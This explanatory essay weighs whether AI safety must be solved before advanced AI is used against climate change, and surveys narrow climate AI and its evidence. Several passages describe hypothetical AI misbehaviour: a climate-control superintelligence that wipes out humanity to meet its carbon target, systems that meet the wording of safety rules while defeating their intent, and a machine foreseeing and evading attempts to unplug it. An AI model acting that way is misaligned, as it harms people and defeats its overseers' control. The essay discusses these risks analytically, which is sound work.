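# Should AI safety be solved before advanced AI is applied to climate change?

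## What exactly is being asked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people cut greenhouse gas emissions and cope with a warmer world, but the data centres that run it use a great deal of electricity. Several companies are also trying to build AI systems that would match or outdo skilled people at most intellectual work. Such systems might speed up clean energy research, but some scientists who study them fear that nobody could control them. The question is whether developers should make advanced AI safe before anyone applies it to climate change.

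Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt spoke on September 26, 2024, at a summit on AI and energy hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank he funds (SCSP, *Memo to the President on AI & Energy*, 2024). The interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for electricity and still keep pace with its climate goals. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, Schmidt replied that the world would miss those goals regardless, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Taken literally, "the problem" was AI's own power demand, and he had just listed better battery materials and lower power-line losses among the remedies. But because he had also said the world would miss its climate goals, critics took him to mean climate change as a whole. Disconnect's *Silicon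 Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* objected that he never considered serious climate action without generative AI.

The opposing statement is older and comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019). In the New York Times, he imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is ordered to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and chooses to do so by reducing the human population to zero. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.) Russell posed this thought experiment as a question, but the worry behind it is clearly that an unsafe system could do more damage than the warming it was meant to stop.

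Schmidt acknowledges that kind of danger. In December 2024 he warned that once AI systems start to improve themselves, people will have to think seriously about unplugging them (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, Fortune). Russell argued that we can't rely on unplugging them, because a machine that outthinks its operators would foresee the attempt. He compared relying on the off switch to relying on finding better moves than a superhuman chess program.

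So the two men do disagree, though perhaps about less than it seems. The same is true of much of the wider argument, because "AI", "solved" and "before" each have several meanings and people rarely say which they mean.

### Which AI?

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as forecasting weather or finding methane leaks. Advanced AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds skilled people in most intellectual work, including research. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly more strictly, as AI that performs at least as well as a human expert on basically any cognitive task that requires no physical action.

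Schmidt seems to have had a general system in mind. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* quotes him calling AI "a universal technology" and "an alien intelligence". Yet a specialised system might deliver better battery materials and lower line losses. In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus complained that Schmidt had conflated different forms of AI, and that the forms that draw the money and the power are not the ones most likely to help the climate. The same confusion can also lead people to wrongly treat stories about a runaway superintelligence as an argument against specialised tools such as methane detectors.

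Today's chatbots fit neither definition well. The large language models behind them are general-purpose, and people disagree about how close the best of them come to advanced AI. They matter to the climate argument because they account for most data centre construction. In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Dotson (2026) expects specialised climate applications to take only a small fraction of the energy that new data centres will use. If that is right, the case for a better weather model does little to justify building the data centres.

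The line between narrow and advanced AI is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Bengio points out that a system would not need every human ability to be dangerous. If it matched the best people at AI research alone, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies and have them build more capable successors, possibly within months. Such a system would still count as narrow under the definition, so a narrow system is not necessarily harmless.

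### What would count as solved?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that this is hard because objectives are difficult to specify completely and correctly. The climate control system in his newspaper example has the right carbon target, but its makers did not specify that people must survive.

Bengio explains why adding a safety rule does not obviously fix this. Developers give a system a main goal, G, and tell it to respect a safety specification, S. They write S in ordinary language, so it only approximates what they want. If the system can reach G while satisfying every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't easily do both, its search for a way to do so tends to find readings that fit the wording of S but not its intent, much as a company's lawyers look for the most profitable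 course that a law technically allows.

AI safety includes alignment, along with the security, testing and oversight that keep an AI system from causing severe harm. A system that does exactly what its user wants is still unsafe if the user wants to build a weapon. Even a safe system may be bad for the planet. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for "planet-centered" AI, argues that well-aligned systems can worsen existing environmental crises when people deploy them at scale. For example, an obedient and secure system could help an oil company find more oil.

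People who want AI safety "solved" may want proof that a system cannot turn on its users, which nobody has. Bengio wrote in 2024 that nobody could offer a method for satisfactorily controlling even the general-purpose systems of that time. He would apparently accept less than proof, since he allows for "strong and clear scientific assurances" in place of guarantees. A tested standard is weaker still, since the system only has to pass an agreed set of trials, which leaves doubt about whatever the trials missed.

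Others would accept any risk below a set level. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI companies, Gan (2026) calls such a level a risk ceiling and defines it as a cap on the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control. One proposal Gan studies comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its example cap is a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.01 give a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

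"Solved" then means reducing the hazard by a specific amount. In Gan's scenario, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if it had no protection. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times to bring it under the ceiling.

The forum post *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing* accepts roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, and perhaps slightly more because AI could help with climate change. A year at the AI Futures Project's example cap carries over a thousand times that risk. The two figures measure slightly different things (existential risk includes more than extinction) and neither rests on data, but they show how people could agree that AI must be "safe enough" and still disagree about how much risk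 that allows.

What counts as a solution also depends on the system. Carlsmith begins his essay series on solving the alignment problem by specifying that he means the version that concerns full-blown superintelligences. Methods that control a weaker system might fail on a superintelligence. Technical success would also leave what Bengio calls the coordination problem, which means stopping any company or government from abusing a powerful system and preventing accidents anywhere on the planet. He adds that if the world coordinated perfectly, it could do without a technical solution, at least for a while, because everyone could refrain from dangerous experiments.

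### Before what?

A demand to solve AI safety before using AI for climate work could apply to research, training, deployment or funding, with very different consequences for the climate.

Gan describes an AI company as using the same chips to serve customers with its existing models, do research to produce stronger ones, and do safety research. Danger accumulates every month that a capable model is in use, and also comes with each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Halting training removes the danger of new steps while the halt lasts, but it doesn't reduce any risk from models already in use.

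If training were halted, climate researchers would keep today's AI tools but have to wait for better ones. The AI Futures Project includes a temporary pause of this kind among its options, with all computing power used to serve customers. A ban on deployment would instead cut researchers off from the systems it covered, while companies could keep building stronger ones internally.

If "before" means stopping all AI research until safety is solved, the rule could also stop safety research, which may need capable models to work with. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

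Priority in funding is a much milder demand, because a government can put its next billion into AI safety or climate work without forbidding anything. A reply in the forum thread *Can AI solve climate change?* treats the question as one about funding and recommends hedging, because AI may be decades off or may disappoint, and more people working on it won't necessarily make it arrive sooner.

### Why the timing matters for the climate

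The question is urgent because delaying emissions cuts adds to long-term warming, which depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, not the amount in any one year. Suppose a country emits one unit a year and cuts to zero in a straight line over 25 years. It emits 12.5 units in all. If it continues at the full rate for ten years and then cuts to zero in a straight line over the remaining fifteen, it reaches zero on the same date but emits 17.5 units, 40 percent more.

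Dotson draws a similar comparison for the United States. Both of his paths end at zero, but the delayed one releases more than four times as much carbon dioxide. He calls the scenarios stylised, and that ratio depends heavily on how long the delay lasts.

He uses the comparison against people who would put off emission cuts until AI supplies a remedy. But it also counts against holding back an AI system that would have brought the cuts forward. The loss from withholding the system is the reduction it would have added to what would have happened anyway, which could be large or close to nothing.

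The answer also depends on whether AI would help with mitigation or adaptation. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Adaptation means reducing the harm from warming that does occur, for instance with flood warnings or heat-tolerant crops. If a better flood forecast arrives a year late, people may die who would have lived, but the delay adds no carbon dioxide to the air. A year's delay in mitigation does, and the added warming stays unless someone later removes that carbon dioxide.

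### Four positions

Like Schmidt, those who want to build AI fast and let it fix the climate expect existing institutions to miss their targets. *The World Needs More Intelligence* (2024), a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, also argues that human intelligence is expensive and artificial intelligence is cheap, so a problem the size of climate change is a reason to push AI development harder. On this view, constraining AI gives up the best chance of solving the problem.

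Under a safety-first ordering, nobody builds or deploys advanced AI, for the climate or anything else, until it meets a stated safety standard. Many who lean this way strongly want the benefits of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the aim as steering AI development, not preventing it, and Bengio sees a good chance of immense gains, including for the environment, if the control and coordination problems are both solved. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the "now or never" choice and argue that rushing would destroy the benefits along with the people waiting for them.

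Another group would use narrow AI systems now and leave advanced AI for later. Marcus suggests moving money from chatbots to special-purpose climate AI. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think narrow systems can speed up the search for medical cures without anyone moving toward superintelligence.

A final group wants climate policy now, whatever AI does. Dotson holds that the clean technologies already exist but political will is missing, while Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, objects to true believers who think no amount of spending or carbon emissions is too much. This position need not be hostile to AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which models the economy and the climate together, concludes that well-designed climate policy complements AI development by protecting the value of what AI investment produces.

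A person can hold several of these views at once. Someone can support carbon pricing, narrow AI for the grid and a halt on advanced AI, and someone who wants to build fast can also want a carbon price. The direct conflict is between building fast and putting safety first, and it applies only to advanced AI. How much that conflict matters depends partly on timing. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* raises the awkward cases, including one where AGI comes late and the climate disasters come early, and another where AGI arrives but climate change remains hard to solve.

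## What does today's AI already do for the climate and the environment?

Most of the AI that helps the climate today is narrow, and researchers were working on it well before chatbots became popular. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019), an early survey, listed many ways that machine learning could cut emissions or help people adapt. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.) The 22 authors included Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI later published the letter that calls for pushing AI development harder. People who now disagree about advanced AI could evidently agree about narrow AI.

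In nearly all of these uses, software makes a prediction from measurements, and then someone acts on it. A better prediction cuts emissions only if someone behaves differently because of it, and the cut only counts if it wouldn't have happened anyway. Some of the results below come from measurements of what people did with a prediction, but others only show that the prediction was good.

### Weather and floods

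Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which requires some of the world's most expensive supercomputers. AI weather models learn from past weather instead. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these models find patterns in historical records too subtle for a person to pick out. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on past global weather and 45 years of tropical cyclone records. The model uses current weather data to predict a storm's path and strength much faster than a physics-based model can. Forecasters at the hurricane center compare its output with other models' before issuing the official forecast, which local officials rely on when deciding whether to evacuate.

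In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, DeepMind's model produced the most accurate track forecasts. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks the National Hurricane Center's official forecast second, followed by the blend of bias-corrected physics models that human forecasters rely on most. DeepMind's model may also have helped predict rapid changes in a storm's intensity, a harder problem on which forecasts had long lagged behind track forecasts. Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* reports that forecasters credited it with predicting these changes accurately.

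The model has now done well in a second season, which makes it less likely that its earlier success was luck. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) shows it ahead of all other publicly available track guidance through September 6, 2026, in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. The second season matters because the earlier season was fairly quiet. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 tropical storms and five hurricanes in the Atlantic in the earlier season, and notes that the center issued fewer forecasts than average.

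This is strong evidence about prediction, since the storms were real and Franklin, who doesn't work for Google, shared the scores. A smaller track error should help people get out of the way, but the scores don't measure how many did. The benefit is adaptation, so it doesn't reduce emissions.

In 2025, a project led by India's agriculture ministry issued AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's local onset for 38 million farmers. Much of the country's agriculture depends on a single rainy season of about four months. A farmer who sows before the rains settle in can lose the seedlings, and one who waits too long loses growing time. Most public forecasts covered only the monsoon's arrival over Kerala, at India's southern tip. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers tested six AI weather models on predicting when continuous rain begins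 in each local area. The project then blended two of the models to give farmers the probability of different onset dates. A related paper, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), credits Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with making the AI models public, and the India Meteorological Department with publishing 125 years of rain gauge data.

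That is an impressive reach for a free forecast, and there is earlier evidence that farmers can benefit from learning the local onset date weeks in advance. But 38 million is the number of farmers the forecasts were for, not the number who changed their planting date or harvested more as a result.

Google's Flood Hub forecasts flooding up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries, according to *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025). Stern and colleagues write that this allows people to avoid flood damage, which costs about $50 billion a year worldwide. Their source is a Google blog post, and the Flood Hub figures describe its coverage. How much damage a warning prevents depends on whether residents receive it, believe it and have somewhere to go.

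### Aircraft contrails

Contrails are the lines of ice cloud that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air. Some last for hours and trap heat. Only about one flight in ten passes through air where a contrail can persist, so an airline could avoid much of this warming by changing the altitude of relatively few flights, if it knew where the humid layers were.

American Airlines and Google tested contrail avoidance on 2,400 transatlantic flights between January and May 2025, as R&D World reports. The trial paper, *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), describes an experiment built into the airline's normal planning software. A machine learning model forecast where contrails would form and how much warming they would cause. If the contrails from an ordinary flight plan were likely to cause more warming than ten tonnes of carbon dioxide, the software drew up a second plan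 that penalised contrails. The researchers randomly assigned pairs of cities to a treatment group or a control group. On treatment routes, the dispatcher (the employee who plans the flight) saw both plans and could pick either, and the pilot didn't have to follow the chosen plan exactly. An algorithm later matched contrails in satellite images to the flights that had made them.

Across the 1,232 flights eligible for avoidance, contrails formed at a rate 11.6 percent lower than in the control group. On the 112 flights that flew the avoidance plan, the rate was 62 percent lower. There was no statistically significant difference in fuel use.

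The 11.6 percent figure is more trustworthy than the 62 percent that press coverage emphasizes, because it compares flights as they were randomly assigned. Dispatchers chose which flights would use the plan, so those 112 flights may have differed from the others in ways that also affected contrails. They made up about 9 percent of the eligible flights, so a 62 percent drop among them would lower the overall rate by only about 5.6 percent. The rest of the 11.6 percent drop may have come from flights that partly followed the plan, or from chance.

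The paper is a preprint, and some of its authors work for Google, American Airlines or the planning software company Flightkeys. One anonymous referee accepted the count of contrails but not the estimate of avoided warming, because it relied on average conditions when the weather on the day matters most. Tharun Sankar, one of the authors, replied that the estimate assigns no warming to a flight unless the satellite saw a contrail. The team also added a second method based on a set of weather forecasts. The two methods estimated that warming from the 112 flights fell by about 69 and 83 percent, so the benefit seems real but its size is still unsettled. A second referee objected that the paper treated the contrail forecast as a black box and didn't deal properly with uncertainty about humidity.

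Still, of the uses covered here, contrail avoidance has the best evidence that AI changed something physical that warms the planet. An earlier, smaller test with American Airlines found a 54 percent reduction in contrails, according to Google Research, but staff had to identify the flights manually. The newer trial shows that the method can work within an airline's normal workflow. It covered eastbound flights, which mostly cross the Atlantic at night, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work in crowded European airspace. Newsday reports that the partners want a larger trial and hope to get contrail forecasts into other companies' planning software.

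Avoiding contrails reduces warming but not carbon dioxide. Each contrail is gone within hours, so a year's delay in avoiding them causes much less lasting warming than a year's delay in cutting carbon dioxide.

### Electricity grids

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, which gets harder as wind and solar power grow. A forecasting model uses weather predictions and a wind farm's past output to estimate how much power the farm will deliver over the next day or so. If the operator trusts that estimate, it can keep fewer gas and coal plants on standby and may have to reduce wind farms' output less often.

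Stern and colleagues cite a 2019 claim by the AI company DeepMind that AI can raise the economic value of wind energy by 20 percent by reducing the need for standby power. A wind farm can earn more by promising its electricity in advance, even if it generates no more than before, so the 20 percent can't be read as a cut in emissions.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that widely adopting existing AI applications could save the electricity sector up to $110 billion a year and free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity. The extra capacity could matter a lot for the climate, because new wind and solar farms often have to wait for a grid connection. But gas plants can use it just as easily, so the effect on emissions depends on what gets connected, which is mostly a matter of policy and prices.

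### Methane, materials and waste

Methane is a potent greenhouse gas and the main ingredient of natural gas. Oil and gas equipment leaks it, often without anyone noticing. Satellites can record the traces that methane leaves in reflected sunlight, and AI can search the images for plumes and locate their source. Someone then alerts the operator, who sends a repair crew. The IEA's *AI and climate change* lists faster leak detection among the ways AI can reduce emissions, though it gives no figure. Unusually few steps separate the AI's prediction from a cut in emissions, but the leak continues if the operator ignores the alert.

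AI that searches for new materials is much further from cutting emissions. Better batteries and solar cells may need compounds that nobody has made yet, and far too many candidates exist to test in a laboratory. DeepMind's GNoME tool narrows the search by predicting which crystal structures could exist. Stern and colleagues report that it identified more than 2 million theoretical structures, over 45 times the number that scientists had found before. These are computer predictions that DeepMind itself announced in 2023. Chemists still have to make a promising material, check that it does something useful, and find a way to manufacture it cheaply. Emissions will fall only when people buy the resulting product and it replaces something dirtier.

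AI can also reduce waste. The start-up Greyparrot uses cameras and image recognition to identify materials at recycling plants so that the plants can sort them better. Stern and colleagues say this significantly increases recycling rates, but they don't say by how much. They also report that Amazon has avoided using over 3 million metric tons of packaging since 2015, partly by using AI to choose the packaging for each item. That figure comes from Amazon and doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to AI rather than other packaging changes.

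### Adding up the savings

There are two public estimates of what uses like these could achieve together. They address different questions, and each depends heavily on an openly stated assumption.

*Energy and AI*, the IEA's 2025 report, estimates that existing AI applications would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 in its Widespread Adoption Case. That equals about 4 percent of the 35 billion tonnes the world emitted by burning fuel in 2024. Most of the examples behind the estimate are modest. A better fuel mix can improve energy efficiency in cement production by more than 2 percent, better routes and driving can make transport 5 to 10 percent more efficient, and smarter control of heating and cooling can save around 10 percent of a building's energy. The estimate excludes any scientific breakthroughs AI might bring.

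The figure of 1.4 billion tonnes is not a forecast, but an estimate of what could happen with widespread adoption, where nearly everyone who could use these tools did so. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure such adoption, and that without the right conditions the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Companies may lack the data, digital equipment or skilled staff. Savings can also disappear through rebound effects, in which greater efficiency or convenience leads people to consume more. The IEA gives the example of passengers who give up public transport for self-driving cars.

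Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an apparently newer IEA assessment that existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, but again only if deployment scales up. That is about 3 percent of the energy that final users consume worldwide.

Stern and colleagues arrive at a much larger number, estimating that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Their estimate covers only three sectors, which together produce nearly half of global emissions.

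| Sector | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes a year | What AI is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | Raise the load factor of solar and wind power by up to 20 percent |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Make alternative proteins tastier and, in the high case, as cheap as meat and milk |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | Increase ride sharing, find cheaper batteries and place chargers better |

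To estimate adoption, the researchers rated each clean technology on a five-step scale for how affordable, attractive and accessible it is. They combined the ratings into a score and matched it to an S-shaped curve based on how quickly similar technologies had spread. Then they judged how much AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and read the higher adoption rate off the curve. The method is sensible enough, but it can't show that AI will make plant-based cheese taste better, because the researchers put that improvement into the model themselves.

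At the low end of the range, more than half of the saving comes from electricity, so the estimate depends heavily on the load factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it actually delivers. Better forecasts can raise the load factor by helping the grid use power that it would otherwise have to turn away. For that alone to raise the load factor by 20 percent, grids would need to be wasting about a sixth of the wind and solar power available to them (0.2 divided by 1.2). Otherwise, AI would also have to help turbines and panels capture more energy. Without any of the electricity saving, the low estimate would fall to 1.4 billion tonnes, which is within the range that Stern and colleagues give for the added emissions from data centres.

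At the high end, food matters most. Alternative proteins would reach a share of 27 to 50 percent by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. This seems the hardest part of the two estimates to believe, because it requires new proteins that people like and that match conventional products on price in every category. Hundreds of millions of people would also have to change what they eat within about a decade.

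Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects and any use of AI that raises emissions. They argue that their total could still be too low, because they also leave out other sectors and how changes in one sector speed up changes in another. Outsiders can't easily check the net effect of these omissions, because Systemiq, the consultancy where several of the authors work, holds the underlying data, which are available only on request.

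The IEA estimate covers carbon dioxide from energy use and counts only AI applications that already exist. Stern and colleagues include food and assume that AI will help discover better products. These choices probably explain most of the gap between the two estimates. It would be a mistake to add the figures together or to treat them as rival answers to the same question.

### How good is the evidence?

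*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) is the strongest criticism of claims like these. Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, examined eight prominent sources, including two chapters of the IEA report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications from Google and Microsoft. He found 154 statements that AI reduces emissions and recorded which type of AI each was about and what evidence it cited.

Only 26 percent of the claims cited published academic research. Another 29 percent cited corporate publications, 8 percent cited news media, other institutions or unpublished papers, and 36 percent cited nothing. Joshi found 150 claims about what he calls traditional AI, such as prediction and image recognition, and four about consumer tools like ChatGPT. He found no case where such a tool had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

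Joshi points out that the IEA report, in claiming AI tools could avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction, cites the website of a cost-estimating company that gives no data to support the claim. He also traced Google's repeated claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030 to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its experience with clients. Stern and colleagues are also wary of this estimate, noting that it isn't peer-reviewed and that AI providers were involved in producing it.

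Google's Solar API uses aerial imagery to work out how much sunlight a roof gets. Google said the tool would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, about 6,000 times the emissions from running it. But the footnotes show that this figure counts all the emissions the rooftop panels would avoid, and many of those homeowners would surely have bought panels anyway. The tool should get credit only for the extra panels it brought about, and Google's figure doesn't show how many there were.

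Joshi's percentages describe eight prominent documents, four of them from Microsoft or its staff, and not the whole field. His "traditional" category also includes narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, and 17 claims where the type of AI was unclear. Removing those 17 still leaves about 86 percent of the claims in the traditional group, so his main finding holds.

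A bigger problem is that Joshi graded citations rather than checking whether the claims are true. A company may have measured a real saving and never published it, and a peer-reviewed paper may report only a simulation. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) goes too far in calling 74 percent of the claims "unproven", because that figure covers every claim without a published academic source. Joshi's post *NEW REPORT* links to his raw data and names Stand.earth as one of the campaign groups that supported the work.

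Joshi also set aside the modelling behind the large global estimates. Stern and colleagues claim that AI would close 36 percent of the gap between current pledges and an ambitious pathway in their three sectors, which Joshi misdescribes as a 36 percent reduction in global emissions. He argues that weak case studies cast doubt on the models as well. This is a fair concern about the IEA's total, but it applies less directly to Stern and colleagues, whose result depends mainly on adoption curves and an assumed load factor. His conclusion that there is no credible basis for expecting a net benefit is therefore stronger than his evidence allows.

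Google defended its estimates, while Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to a Guardian article copied on e-mc2.gr as *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. Both sides accept that AI has some benefits. Joshi accepts that some of the examples include measured, real-world cuts, and an otherwise scathing piece in Tech Policy Press says older AI systems have brought "genuine—if modest" gains. The two sides disagree about whether these gains add up to billions of tonnes, and nobody has measured anything close to that.

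Joshi also counted 18 claims about adaptation separately and left them out of his main results, so his percentages exclude weather forecasting, one of the uses of today's AI with the best evidence behind it.

### What this means for the order

None of the systems described here is advanced AI. DeepMind's hurricane model can't plan a project or do research in another field, and using it to forecast storms doesn't require solving the alignment of superintelligence first. Solving AI safety before applying advanced AI would therefore leave all of these tools in use. Rolnick, like Marcus, distinguishes climate-friendly AI from energy-intensive AI, and writes in a social media post that Joshi quotes that "we can have the former without the latter".

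This is more evidence against Schmidt's bet than for it. Better hurricane track forecasts and fewer contrails are good reasons to fund weather models and contrail trials, but we can learn little from them about whether a far more general system would fix the climate. The case for more capable AI has to rest on things today's tools haven't delivered, such as the cheap proteins and better batteries in the estimate by Stern and colleagues.

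Narrow systems can still do harm, as any software can when people depend on it. A hurricane model trained on past storms might do badly on a storm unlike any of them, so forecasters have good reason to keep running physics-based models beside it. An error in the monsoon forecast could mislead millions of farmers in the same week. Engineers already know how to limit such risks by testing a system against past records, comparing it with a second method and letting a trained person make the final decision.

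That last precaution limited the benefit in the contrail trial. Dispatchers and pilots were free to put other concerns first, and about nine in ten eligible flights did not follow the avoidance plan as drawn up. An airline that wanted a reduction closer to 62 percent would be tempted to let the software choose the route on its own.

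## How much of the remaining climate problem could more capable AI solve?

People who think AI will fix the climate have in mind systems that carry out scientific research themselves, rather than ones that produce better storm forecasts. The best-known statements of that hope come from the heads of two companies trying to build AI that does research.

### The optimistic case

In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), OpenAI CEO Sam Altman lists "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expects to become commonplace, alongside a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and three thousand days would be late 2032. He mentions the climate only once and doesn't explain how AI would fix it, beyond saying that near-limitless intelligence and abundant energy would let people both have great ideas and carry them out.

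Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expects such AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and to make mitigation so much cheaper and less disruptive that many objections to it would no longer apply. But he says technology isn't the only thing holding back progress on climate change.

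The argument is that AI would speed up research into energy storage, new materials and perhaps fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Clean energy would then become cheaper than fossil fuel, so people would switch to save money without governments having to make them. Cheap carbon removal would deal with any remaining emissions.

Altman has since become more confident about the science. In November 2026, he told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that within a year AI had gone from trailing the best scientists to mostly outperforming them, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). WAM's *UAE world's most forward-looking country for AI adoption* (2026) reports that he thinks the ability AI has shown in mathematics could extend to other sciences and to hard problems in energy production. A month later, he said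 OpenAI's next models would help people "discover new science", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

His energy claim in Abu Dhabi was much more modest than "fixing the climate". He hoped that AI would make more energy available to the world than it consumes. That energy would not necessarily be cleaner. He made the claim at a petroleum conference, just after OpenAI had agreed to let Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's oil company, use its most advanced models.

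In October, International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says People Must Accept AI's 'Bad Things'* (2026) reported Altman's view that people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) replied that the industry relies on what AI will supposedly do instead of what it can do now. That criticism applies to the climate argument but doesn't refute it, because the case for any technology that doesn't exist yet has to rest on a forecast. We can at least compare the forecast with what has held energy technologies back so far.

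### How much still needs inventing?

Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. According to the IEA's *Advancing Clean Energy Demonstration Projects*, for the energy sector to reach net zero in 2050, about 35 percent of that year's emission cuts must come from technologies that are not yet on the market, including some for heavy industry and long-distance transport. The figure comes from a 2023 roadmap, and the agency doesn't seem to have published a newer one.

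The 35 percent applies to the year 2050. In the near term, the IEA says, existing technologies and measures can deliver almost all the cuts. Warming depends on total emissions over time, so new technology matters less than the 35 percent figure implies. If the yearly cut grows linearly from zero now to its full size in 2050, and the share that depends on new technology grows linearly from zero to 35 percent, new technology would account for about 23 percent of all the carbon dioxide avoided by 2050.

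AI could contribute more than that, because research can also make existing products better and cheaper. But AI shouldn't get credit for all 23 percent, since people are already developing these technologies without advanced AI. An earlier IEA roadmap put the 2050 share at almost 50 percent. Part of the drop to 35 percent may reflect changes in the scenario, but the agency also reports real progress.

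Carbon removal is even harder to assess, because net-zero scenarios are a poor guide to what a very cheap new technology would do. Hauber (2026), in *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage (CCUS)*, reports that the IEA's newer net-zero scenario gets less than 5 percent of its cuts from carbon capture, and over 82 percent from renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency. Carbon capture's share is small partly because of its high costs, which a breakthrough might bring down, so the small share doesn't show that a breakthrough would matter little.

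### From discovery to political choice

Before an energy technology does the climate much good, researchers have to discover something that works, a company has to demonstrate it at full size, and industry has to build it in large numbers. Governments and voters also have to support it, or at least allow it.

Intelligence should help most with discovery. Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He thinks major biological discoveries could come ten or more times as often if there were many more talented researchers. One of his examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used for general gene editing. The delay came mostly from a missing idea, and AI could shorten delays of that kind.

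Some energy research probably resembles this, including the search for new battery materials. Fusion may instead face a limit like the one in Amodei's example of particle physics, because both fields depend on experiments with large, expensive machines. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei suspects that even a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

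For the same reason, AI's success in mathematics is only limited evidence of what it could do for energy. Altman claimed in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, by using 10,000 AI agents for about four days. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems.) The National could not immediately verify the claim. Even if it is correct, mathematicians can use a proof once it is written and checked, whereas a new battery must also be manufactured in a factory before anyone can use it.

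A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei's picture is too conservative. Amodei describes AI that resembles top human experts running much faster, and the commenter sees no reason for progress to stop there. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter but thinks other limits will increasingly determine how fast science moves. The commenter may be right that Amodei underestimates how much a far smarter system could achieve in a laboratory, but people would still have to build the reactor even if a superintelligence designed a perfect one on its first day.

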